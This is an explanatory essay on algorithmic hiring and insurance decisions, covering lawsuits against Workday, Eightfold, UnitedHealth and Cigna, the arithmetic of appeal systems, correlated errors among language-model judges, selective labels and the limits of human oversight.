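Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a degree in finance and experience in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that employers turned him down for every one. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He says Hewlett Packard Enterprise also rejected him for a job with much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

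A run of 100 rejections is weaker evidence of automated screening than it sounds. If each application had a 2% chance of leading to an interview, about 13% of people would get no interview from 100 applications. At a 5% chance, fewer than 1% would. The rejection at 1 a.m. is better evidence that software was involved, though an employer's own knockout question could also have caused it.

Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its tools put applicants at a disadvantage because of race, age or disability. Workday replied that the discrimination laws cover employers and that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly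 claimed that employers delegated their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates to Workday's software. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers who use it don't. Without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be responsible for intentional discrimination. Her reasoning depends on the software doing more than mechanically applying the employer's criteria, so software that only asks whether applicants hold a required licence might not make its supplier an agent.

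The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim. Workday argued that it makes no recommendations, so no applicant could have been denied a recommendation. Judge Lin answered that an applicant with a "low" skills match might count as having been denied one. But at this stage Mobley had to show little more than that his claim was plausible, and the order did not find that the tools discriminate.

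Workday has since tried twice more to narrow the case, with partial success each time. In March 2026, Lin dismissed certain California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs revise them. She also held that the federal age-discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In June she dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and struck a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for how it screened its own staff. But she let the revised California claims proceed, because the plaintiffs say that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that suppliers based in California may therefore face claims under its law from applicants in other states.

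Workday denies the allegations. Its *Trust by Design* states that the company's AI does not make hiring decisions and is "not designed to automatically reject candidates". It adds that Workday's recruiting tools aren't trained on protected characteristics and that there is no evidence they harm protected groups. But even if the AI rejects no one, a recruiter who reads only 50 applications will not see the rest. A model that isn't trained on protected characteristics can still infer age from a graduation date, and Mobley's résumé shows that he graduated in 1995.

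More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the group. Each customer chooses whether to turn on the AI features. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled any of these features as from 112 that had.

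This is Workday's best argument. It undermines any inference from rejection alone, and it suggests that shared software can't explain most of these people's difficulties. But most employers reject or ignore most applicants, so the comparison would not reveal a modest age bias among the 112. Testing for one would require knowing each scored applicant's age and score, and whether they got an interview.

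Neither side has made such a test public. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Workday has tested its software for bias, but a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results, Law360 reported. Applicants therefore have to take the company's word that there is no evidence of harm unless they can produce their own, though the privilege doesn't imply that the results were bad. Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

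### The right to see a score

The case against Eightfold takes a different approach, relying on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law. The act covers reports about a person's character or reputation that a company supplies for decisions about credit, insurance or employment. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal for two senior product jobs in December 2025. She applied through web pages that Eightfold hosted and got no interview. She and Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager, sued in early 2026.

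If a Match Score is a consumer report, the law already gives applicants many of the protections that hiring otherwise lacks. An employer would have to tell an applicant in a separate document that it intends to obtain a report, and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it would have to give her a copy and a description of her rights. She could ask Eightfold for the information it holds and its sources, and Eightfold would have to investigate anything she said was wrong. The National Law Review explains that the plaintiffs don't have to prove the score was biased or inaccurate, only that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures. Damages run from $100 to $1,000 per wilful violation, and Eightfold says it draws on more than a billion profiles, so the total could be large.

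Eightfold argues that the FCRA does not regulate its business because it supplies software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants have provided, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company later added that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports. Kistler and Bhaumik point to Eightfold's privacy policy, which they say describes taking professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow.

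Much may depend on which account of the data is right. An employer that uses software to compare its own applicants' résumés looks much like a recruiter with a spreadsheet, while a supplier that adds information from elsewhere, keeps it and uses it for other employers looks more like a credit bureau. The complaint alleges that Eightfold can reuse an applicant's data when she applies for other jobs. If so, an error in her profile could lower her score with several employers, and she would have no way to find the error.

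In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the FCRA, issued guidance that supported the plaintiffs' reading but later rescinded it (Rumage, 2026). The case moved from state to federal court, and Eightfold's request to dismiss it was apparently still undecided in late 2026.

A win would most help applicants whose profiles contain errors, such as the wrong employer, because they could have them corrected. An applicant whose details are accurate but whom the model gives a low chance of success might see her score and have nothing factual to dispute, and the law would not require the employer to read her application.

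The FCRA's requirement of notice before a rejection is also hard to apply to ranking. It works well for a background check on one finalist, when the employer can send the report and wait for a reply. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the employer never formally rejects the 950 whose applications go unread. The complaint treats a low ranking as an adverse action in itself, which would entitle all 950 to see their reports beforehand. If the court disagrees, the applicants ranked lowest could be the least likely to learn of errors in their reports.

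## How wrongful refusals survive an appeal system

Employers rarely let rejected applicants appeal, but insurers, benefit agencies and large platforms usually do. An appeal system corrects a wrongful refusal only if the person appeals, the gate passes the appeal to a human reviewer, and the reviewer reverses the refusal. The share of wrongful refusals that it corrects is therefore

*a* × *g* × *h*,

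where *a* is the chance that a wronged person appeals, *g* is the chance that the gate passes that appeal, and *h* is the chance that the reviewer then corrects the refusal. Each chance assumes that the previous step has happened. In particular, *g* concerns only appeals against wrongful refusals, so a gate that passes half of all appeals could still have a *g* of 10%.

Because the three chances multiply, the share of wrongful refusals that are overturned can't be higher than the smallest of them. If only one wronged person in ten appeals, 90% of wrongful refusals will stand even if the gate and the reviewers make no mistakes.

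### How a gate can raise the overturn rate and help fewer people

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. 10% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal (100 appeals), as do 2% of the 9,000 rightly refused (180 appeals). Reviewers correct 80% of the wrongful refusals they see and reverse no others. The agency then adds a gate that passes to reviewers 40% of the appeals against wrongful refusals and 10% of the rest.

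| | No gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals reviewed | 100 | 40 |
| Rightful refusals reviewed | 180 | 18 |
| Total reviews | 280 | 58 |
| Refusals overturned | 80 | 32 |
| Overturn rate | 29% | 55% |
| Share of wrongful refusals corrected | 8% | 3.2% |

The higher overturn rate could be misread as evidence that the agency's decisions had got worse or that appeals were working better. The agency made the same 10,000 decisions in both columns, and 48 people who would have won their appeals now lose them.

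The gate also saves 222 reviews. It does harm if the agency would otherwise give every appeal a full review, but it helps if the alternative is a backlog that staff would never clear. For example, if the agency had enough staff for only 58 reviews, choosing 58 appeals at random would turn up about 21 wrongful refusals, of which reviewers would correct 17. With the gate, they correct 32.

### What the published appeal figures show

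Medicare Advantage insurers report their prior authorization decisions and appeals to the government. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research group KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

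Multiplying the two rates shows that appeals reversed about 9.3% of all the denials, or roughly 380,000. Reviewers upheld another 2.2%, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%. Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%.

KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the required documents. Such a denial is still wrongful, since a careful reviewer with all the evidence would reverse it, but the insurer may have decided reasonably based on the documents it had.

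A high overturn rate can mean that an insurer makes many mistakes or that only people with strong cases appeal. Figures from traditional Medicare in 2022 fit the second explanation better. Patients and suppliers appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials, and 26.3% succeeded. But not all Medicare Advantage insurers fit this pattern. Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51%) among them, though it is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals.

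Appeals are much rarer in the plans that individuals buy through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denied claims from doctors and hospitals in the plans' networks. Members appealed at least 263,000 of them, about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal |
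|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | 0.3% | about 34% | 0.1% |

The HealthCare.gov figures cover bills for care patients had already received, while the Medicare figures cover requests for approval, so the rows are not directly comparable. Many of the 85 million denials probably didn't deserve an appeal. Insurers cited administrative reasons, such as duplicate claims or missing information, for 25% of them and medical necessity for only 5%. Healthcare Dive reports that insurers argue most denials concern care that was unnecessary, not covered or wrongly billed. A provider can also fix a billing mistake by filing a new claim, and the old one may still count as a denial that nobody appealed.

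Patients report appealing far more often. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. One in five said that in the past year an insurer had denied care a doctor recommended for them or a family member, and about half of this group had appealed. Among those who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30% got the recommended care approved and 25% got different care approved. Of those who challenged a denied bill, 33% got it reduced or cancelled.

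If half of patients appeal and 30% of them get the care their doctor recommended, appeals fully reverse about 15% of prior authorization denials. The survey probably overstates formal appeals, because people are more likely to remember a refused operation than a rejected duplicate bill, and some may have counted complaining by phone as a challenge. Response rates were also low. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal.

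An appeal can also succeed too late to help much. Nearly 80% of people who had received an answer to a prior authorization appeal told the Commonwealth Fund they had waited two weeks or more. A late approval still counts as a success in overturn rates, even if the patient's condition worsened during the wait.

### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, its tool for estimating how long members will need care after leaving hospital, say the company knows the tool has "a 90% error rate". The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) derives this well-known figure from appeals, alleging "upon information and belief" that they reverse more than 90% of denials. That phrase means the plaintiffs believe the statement but do not claim to know it first-hand.

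The complaint's 90% figure can only refer to denials that someone appealed, which is how Healthcare Dive reported it in 2023. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so appeals could not have reversed 90% of all denials. That 0.2% comes from a KFF analysis of marketplace plans in 2021, not Medicare Advantage, where the appeal rate for prior authorization denials is more than 50 times as high.

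UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and says the 90% figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market. If so, it isn't specific to nH Predict. KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed prior authorization denials each year from 2019 to 2024.

A 90% overturn rate for nH Predict cases alone would be a bad sign for UnitedHealth, but it would not prove that 90% of denials were wrongful. The two rates would match only if wrongly and rightly refused patients were equally likely to appeal. If wrongly refused patients were five times as likely to appeal, as in the worked example, and reviewers made no mistakes, a 90% overturn rate would mean that about 64% of denials were wrongful. For only 10% to be wrongful, wrongly refused patients would have to be 81 times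 as likely to appeal.

A wrongful denial is also different from a wrong prediction. If the tool assesses 1,000 patients and 100 of them lose coverage, 90 wrongly, then 90% of the denials are wrongful, but the tool may have been right about most of the other 900 patients. Measuring its error rate would require comparing its estimates with the care that all 1,000 needed. UnitedHealth also says that doctors, not the tool, decide whether to deny coverage.

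Reviewing a representative sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, would show more about how often denials are wrong than the overturn rate does. The UnitedHealth lawsuit may produce something similar. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company must identify the medical directors and care coordinators involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

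The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth asks for updated medical records as soon as a patient wins an appeal, so that it can start the process again. UnitedHealth denies this. If the allegation is true, some successful appeals would have given patients only a little more time in care.

### Who does not appeal

People who had not appealed told the Commonwealth Fund that they thought it would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. That share was lowest among marketplace members, at 34%, and was 58% among people with Medicare.

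Other people decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. Oscar, a man in his 30s in a Commonwealth Fund focus group, paid for his lab tests after his insurer refused to, because he was busy and worried about his credit record. Mary, a woman in her 20s, still has the health problem that led to her tests, but she doesn't want to go back to the doctor and risk another denial, so she may go without further care even though her insurer hasn't refused it.

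These reasons have little to do with whether the denial was right. A patient may be too ill to pursue a strong case, or may pursue a weak one because their doctor is persistent. The worked example assumes that wronged people are five times as likely to appeal, but the real ratio could be much smaller.

Michigan provides a rare check because the state later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them, some 44,000. The state auditor's figure suggests that only 8% of the 4,955 cases that went to appeal ended with the finding upheld. If so, appeals corrected about 4,600 wrongful findings, and the share corrected, *a* × *g* × *h*, was around 9%. The people who appealed had stronger cases on average, but the findings against most of those who didn't appeal were also wrong.

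### When the gate repeats the first mistake

The value of *g* depends heavily on whether the gate and the first decision-maker go wrong in the same cases. Suppose software makes the first decision and a second model acts as the gate, passing an appeal whenever it disagrees with the refusal. Each is wrong in a share *p* of all cases, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. If the first model is wrong, the chance that the gate is also wrong is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). The gate therefore passes a share

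*g* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*)

of the appeals against wrongful refusals. If both models are wrong 8% of the time and err independently, *g* is 92%. If the gate is the same model reading the same file, *ρ* is close to 1 and *g* is close to zero, even though the gate is still right in 92% of cases overall. An institution that tests its gate on ordinary cases could miss this completely.

Shared data can have the same effect. Two different models will misjudge an applicant if they both use a profile that lists the wrong employer. Meta's image bank applied one reviewer's mistake to every copy of a cartoon. A missing document can mislead any number of models, as well as a human reviewer.

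Missing evidence was a large part of the reason Amazon sellers' appeals were wrongly rejected. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) studied appeals that a senior reviewer examined after a more junior one had rejected them. The senior reviewer often reversed the rejection after making checks that the first reviewer had skipped, such as verifying an invoice or looking up a supplier. Cases that ended in a reversal involved more than twice as many checks as the others.

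A language model given only the case file matched the senior reviewers' decisions 70.8% of the time. The figure rose to 87.5% when Du and colleagues let the model ask for missing information instead of guessing, and counted a request as correct if the file lacked what was needed. Their full system, which also looks up how reviewers resolved similar disputes, reached 95.8%.

In its first four weeks of live use, the full system handled 136 appeals. It recommended reinstating 47 of the 48 sellers that human reviewers reinstated, and none of those they kept blocked. The sample is small and comes from one company, but it is good evidence that a gate doesn't have to repeat the first decision's mistakes. Knowing which evidence was missing seems to have helped a great deal.

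### How often different language models make the same mistakes

Recent measurements suggest that when one company's model wrongly refuses someone, screening the appeal with another company's model helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

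With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives a *g* of about 40%, the same as in the worked example. So a model that is right 92% of the time would pass only about two in five appeals against wrongful refusals by another such model. Judging chatbot answers is a different task from judging appeals, so this is only a rough guide.

Adding more models doesn't help much either. Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges a group of *n* is equivalent to by dividing *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges. The three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models, with a lower average correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5.

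The correlation was lower between models of different strength, averaging only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller one that anyone can download. On these figures, a smaller model that is right 66% of the time would catch slightly more than half of a leading model's wrongful refusals, compared with 40% for a second leading model. But it would also flag about a third of the rightful refusals, compared with about 4% for the second leading model, so many more cases would need review.

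In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested an arrangement closer to a gate, where a cheap model decides the easy cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. The task was to grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against set criteria. They looked at cases where the cheap model was most confident but disagreed with the human graders. On these cases, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistakes of one cheap model, and 86.5% repeated those of another. If the errors had been independent, about half of the verdicts would have done so.

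Escalating uncertain cases therefore saved money but added little accuracy, at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model. The language models cost at least 16 times as much as the cheap ones and were often no better, so using the cheap model first makes financial sense. Some of the apparent mistakes may reflect a stricter reading of the criteria than the human graders used. But the finding about confident errors should concern any institution that escalates only when its software is unsure, because a second model would probably miss the same cases.

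Models seem to share mistakes in legal questions too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority sometimes outvoted models that had the right answer.

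Better models won't necessarily solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate ones shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. They also had 20 models rate real résumés and simulated a market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently at random, almost every applicant would have got at least one interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them were presumably a poor fit for the job, but the result suggests that applying to employers with different software protects applicants less than it appears to.

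People's errors may overlap less than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. This is a reason to include a person in the process even if the software is more accurate on average, provided the person forms an independent view.

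Not every study finds so much overlap. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models had very similar patterns of error across 62 tasks, but Claude's and Gemini's patterns had almost nothing in common with each other or with the rest. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of ancient Buddhist texts from Pali. Of 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had major errors from only one model and none had them from all four, though the count covers only translations that the researchers had already flagged as unusual. The overlap evidently depends on the task and the pair of models, so an institution would have to measure it on its own refusals, and would first need to know which of those were wrong.

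### Learning only from the cases that people reviewed

Institutions mostly find out that a refusal was wrong when someone reviews it. This creates a problem called selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). Medicine has long had a version of this problem because doctors order a definitive test only for some patients, so the records may not show which of the others had the disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that testing a diagnostic model only on patients with a recorded result can badly misstate how well it will work on everyone else.

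In the worked example, after the agency adds the gate, its records contain 32 overturned refusals. They contain no corrections for the 60 wrongly refused people whose appeals the gate closed, or the 900 who never appealed. If the agency counted only overturned refusals as errors, it would put its error rate at 0.3% when the actual rate is 10%.

A gate trained on such records can learn to wrongly refuse the same kinds of appeals as the gate before it. Suppose a platform wrongly bans 1,000 people whose accounts hackers had used and another 1,000 whose photos its software had misread, and all of them appeal. The old gate passes 50 of the hacking appeals and 700 of the photo appeals to reviewers, who restore 80% of the accounts they see, so 40 hacking appeals and 560 photo appeals succeed.

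All 2,000 bans were wrong, but if the platform trains a new gate on all the appeals and counts the unreviewed ones as correct bans, the new gate will learn that hacking appeals succeed 4% of the time and photo appeals 56%. It will probably pass even fewer hacking appeals than the old gate did, leaving fewer examples for the next version to learn from.

Leaving the unreviewed appeals out of the training data is better but doesn't solve the problem. The new gate would be trained on only 50 hacking appeals, and these might be unusual, perhaps because the users had supplied login records. It would learn little about people who say they were hacked but have no proof. If the platform then tested the new gate on the reviewed appeals, the test would leave out the same people, so the gate could score very well even if it wrongly refused them.

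The problem is common wherever past decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring and content moderation among the fields where researchers have found it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studies it in child-protection hotlines, where the agency learns what happened to a child only if a worker decides the call deserves investigation.

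De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling some of the gaps with the judgment of experienced staff. If staff consistently make the same decision about a certain kind of case, the model can treat that decision as the missing outcome. This could help with clear-cut cases, but staff may also agree because they make the same mistake. For example, if every reviewer distrusts people who say they were hacked, their agreement would only confirm the gate's error.

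Statisticians can also give extra weight to the reviewed cases that most resemble the unreviewed ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which outcomes from selected cases can give a precise answer about the rest. Among cases with the same recorded facts, selection must not depend on the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. Appeals often fail the first condition, because a patient may decide to appeal after her doctor tells her something that isn't in the insurer's file. A gate with a fixed cut-off fails the second, because appeals that score below it have no chance of review unless the institution sends some to a person at random.

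## What human reviewers add and where they fail

An appeal that reaches a human reviewer can still fail because of how the reviewer works. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a blood test and the patient appeals. One reviewer might open her medical record, read her doctor's letter and phone the doctor about a missing result. Another might see only two billing codes and a recommendation to refuse, with 49 more cases on the same screen. In both cases, the insurer can say that a doctor reviewed the appeal.

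The value of human review depends on what evidence the reviewer sees, how long they have, whether they see the software's recommendation before forming their own view, and whether they can reject it without getting into trouble. With enough time and information, a reviewer can ask for a missing document or notice something the form had no box for. HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is especially important in ambiguous cases.

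### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for certain tests and treatments that patients have already had. Software compares the procedure on the bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they match, Cigna pays automatically; if not, the claim goes to one of its medical directors. On paper, this is the same approve-only rule that other insurers follow.

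Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Internal documents showed that they refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

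The savings depended on doctors not reading the files. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without question. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than a proper review would have cost.

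Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. By comparison, members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials, according to figures that a House committee cited and ProPublica reported. People may be less willing to fight over a bill for a few hundred dollars than over treatment they haven't had yet.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show a previously documented deficiency, although one could hardly have been documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. The second Cigna doctor gave a reason that referred to the records, so his mistake was different from signing without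 reading, and more time per case would not necessarily have prevented it.

Cigna's doctors also had time targets for the cases they did examine individually. In early 2022, the company's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in four minutes. A long hospital record takes more time than that to review, though a simple request may take less.

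### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna (2023) called the reporting inaccurate and said that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm. It said the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. If that share held during the two months in question, the software paid about 4.7 million claims while the doctors denied 300,000. A doctor's office can correct a wrong code and resubmit the bill, and providers in Cigna's network should not charge the patient for a denied test. Cigna also said that its medical directors review mismatched claims and have no incentive to deny them.

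Whether Cigna's PxDx software counts as AI has no bearing on whether a doctor considered the claim. The reason for having a doctor look is that a diagnosis code can't show why a particular patient needed a test. The harm may have been limited, because PxDx did not stop anyone from getting a test and many of the refusals may have been correct under Cigna's coverage rules.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, because they used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading of the plans in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes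 the button" conflicts with their plain language.

At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let the patients pursue claims that Cigna had broken its duties as a plan administrator and violated California law. He removed three of the six patients from the remaining claims because Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx never handled their bills.

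In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That list doesn't include the patient's medical record. The company also said its doctors would reverse a refusal on appeal if they received information showing the test was necessary. The appeal is therefore the first time anyone considers the patient's circumstances, and Cigna expected 95% of people not to appeal.

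The case was still open in August 2026. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) reports that Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In it, both sides proposed to continue arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The documents should include better evidence of what the doctors saw and did than a spreadsheet average.

### How people respond to wrong recommendations

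The software's recommendation can still mislead reviewers who do read the file. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment cited by the EDPS, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

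These figures probably overstate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because a correct one also raises accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone. Still, all of them could see the image and were trained to read it. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

Human reviewers in hiring can also adopt an AI's bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a 2025 University of Washington experiment in which 528 participants repeatedly chose three of five applicants to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled race. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice, but they followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took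 a test designed to reveal unconscious associations, a modest improvement for an employer relying on human review to catch discrimination.

A larger study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that professionals often ignored AI advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of real applicants for a small job or loan, and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants performed. The job was adding up numbers for five minutes.

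Gaudeul and colleagues randomly assigned professionals to receive advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans, or no advice. The professionals knew which kind of model they had, and those with the generic one had read that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Those with the fair model were no more likely to follow its advice than those with the generic one. Even when a model rated one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

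This limited influence still changed who benefited. Professionals without AI favoured women over men. Those using the fair model showed no gender preference, and those using the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that published a summary of the study, concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination.

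Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either model, so they were rejecting good advice as well as biased advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Independent reviewers are valuable only if they disagree with the software in the right cases. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and said they rarely learned whether their decisions turned out well.

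The study compared pairs of applicants and did not test appeals, where a reviewer must decide whether to reverse a refusal. I would be cautious about applying the 55% figure to a claims office, where managers count how many cases a reviewer clears.

 Staff there may follow the software far more often.

Showing reviewers the AI's recommendation later changes how often they agree with it, but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional view before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. An institution that adopts this order would need to check whether its reviewers catch more mistakes or just defend their first impressions.

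### Permission to disagree

The EDPS points out that reviewers may also hesitate to override software because they fear the consequences if the software turns out to be right. Reviewers can blame the system for a mistake if they followed its recommendation, but have to explain the mistake themselves if they rejected it. Some of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness.

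Sometimes the people overseeing a system cannot change its results. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that institutions treat a system as if it were making decisions by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It would have been sensible to treat PxDx, Cigna's system for reviewing insurance claims, in this way.

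### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He concludes that the policies give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame the staff overseeing them when something goes wrong.

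Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under this approach, an insurer could not satisfy a regulator by stating that a doctor signs every refusal. It would have to test whether its doctors notice wrong refusals, given the screen and the time they actually have.

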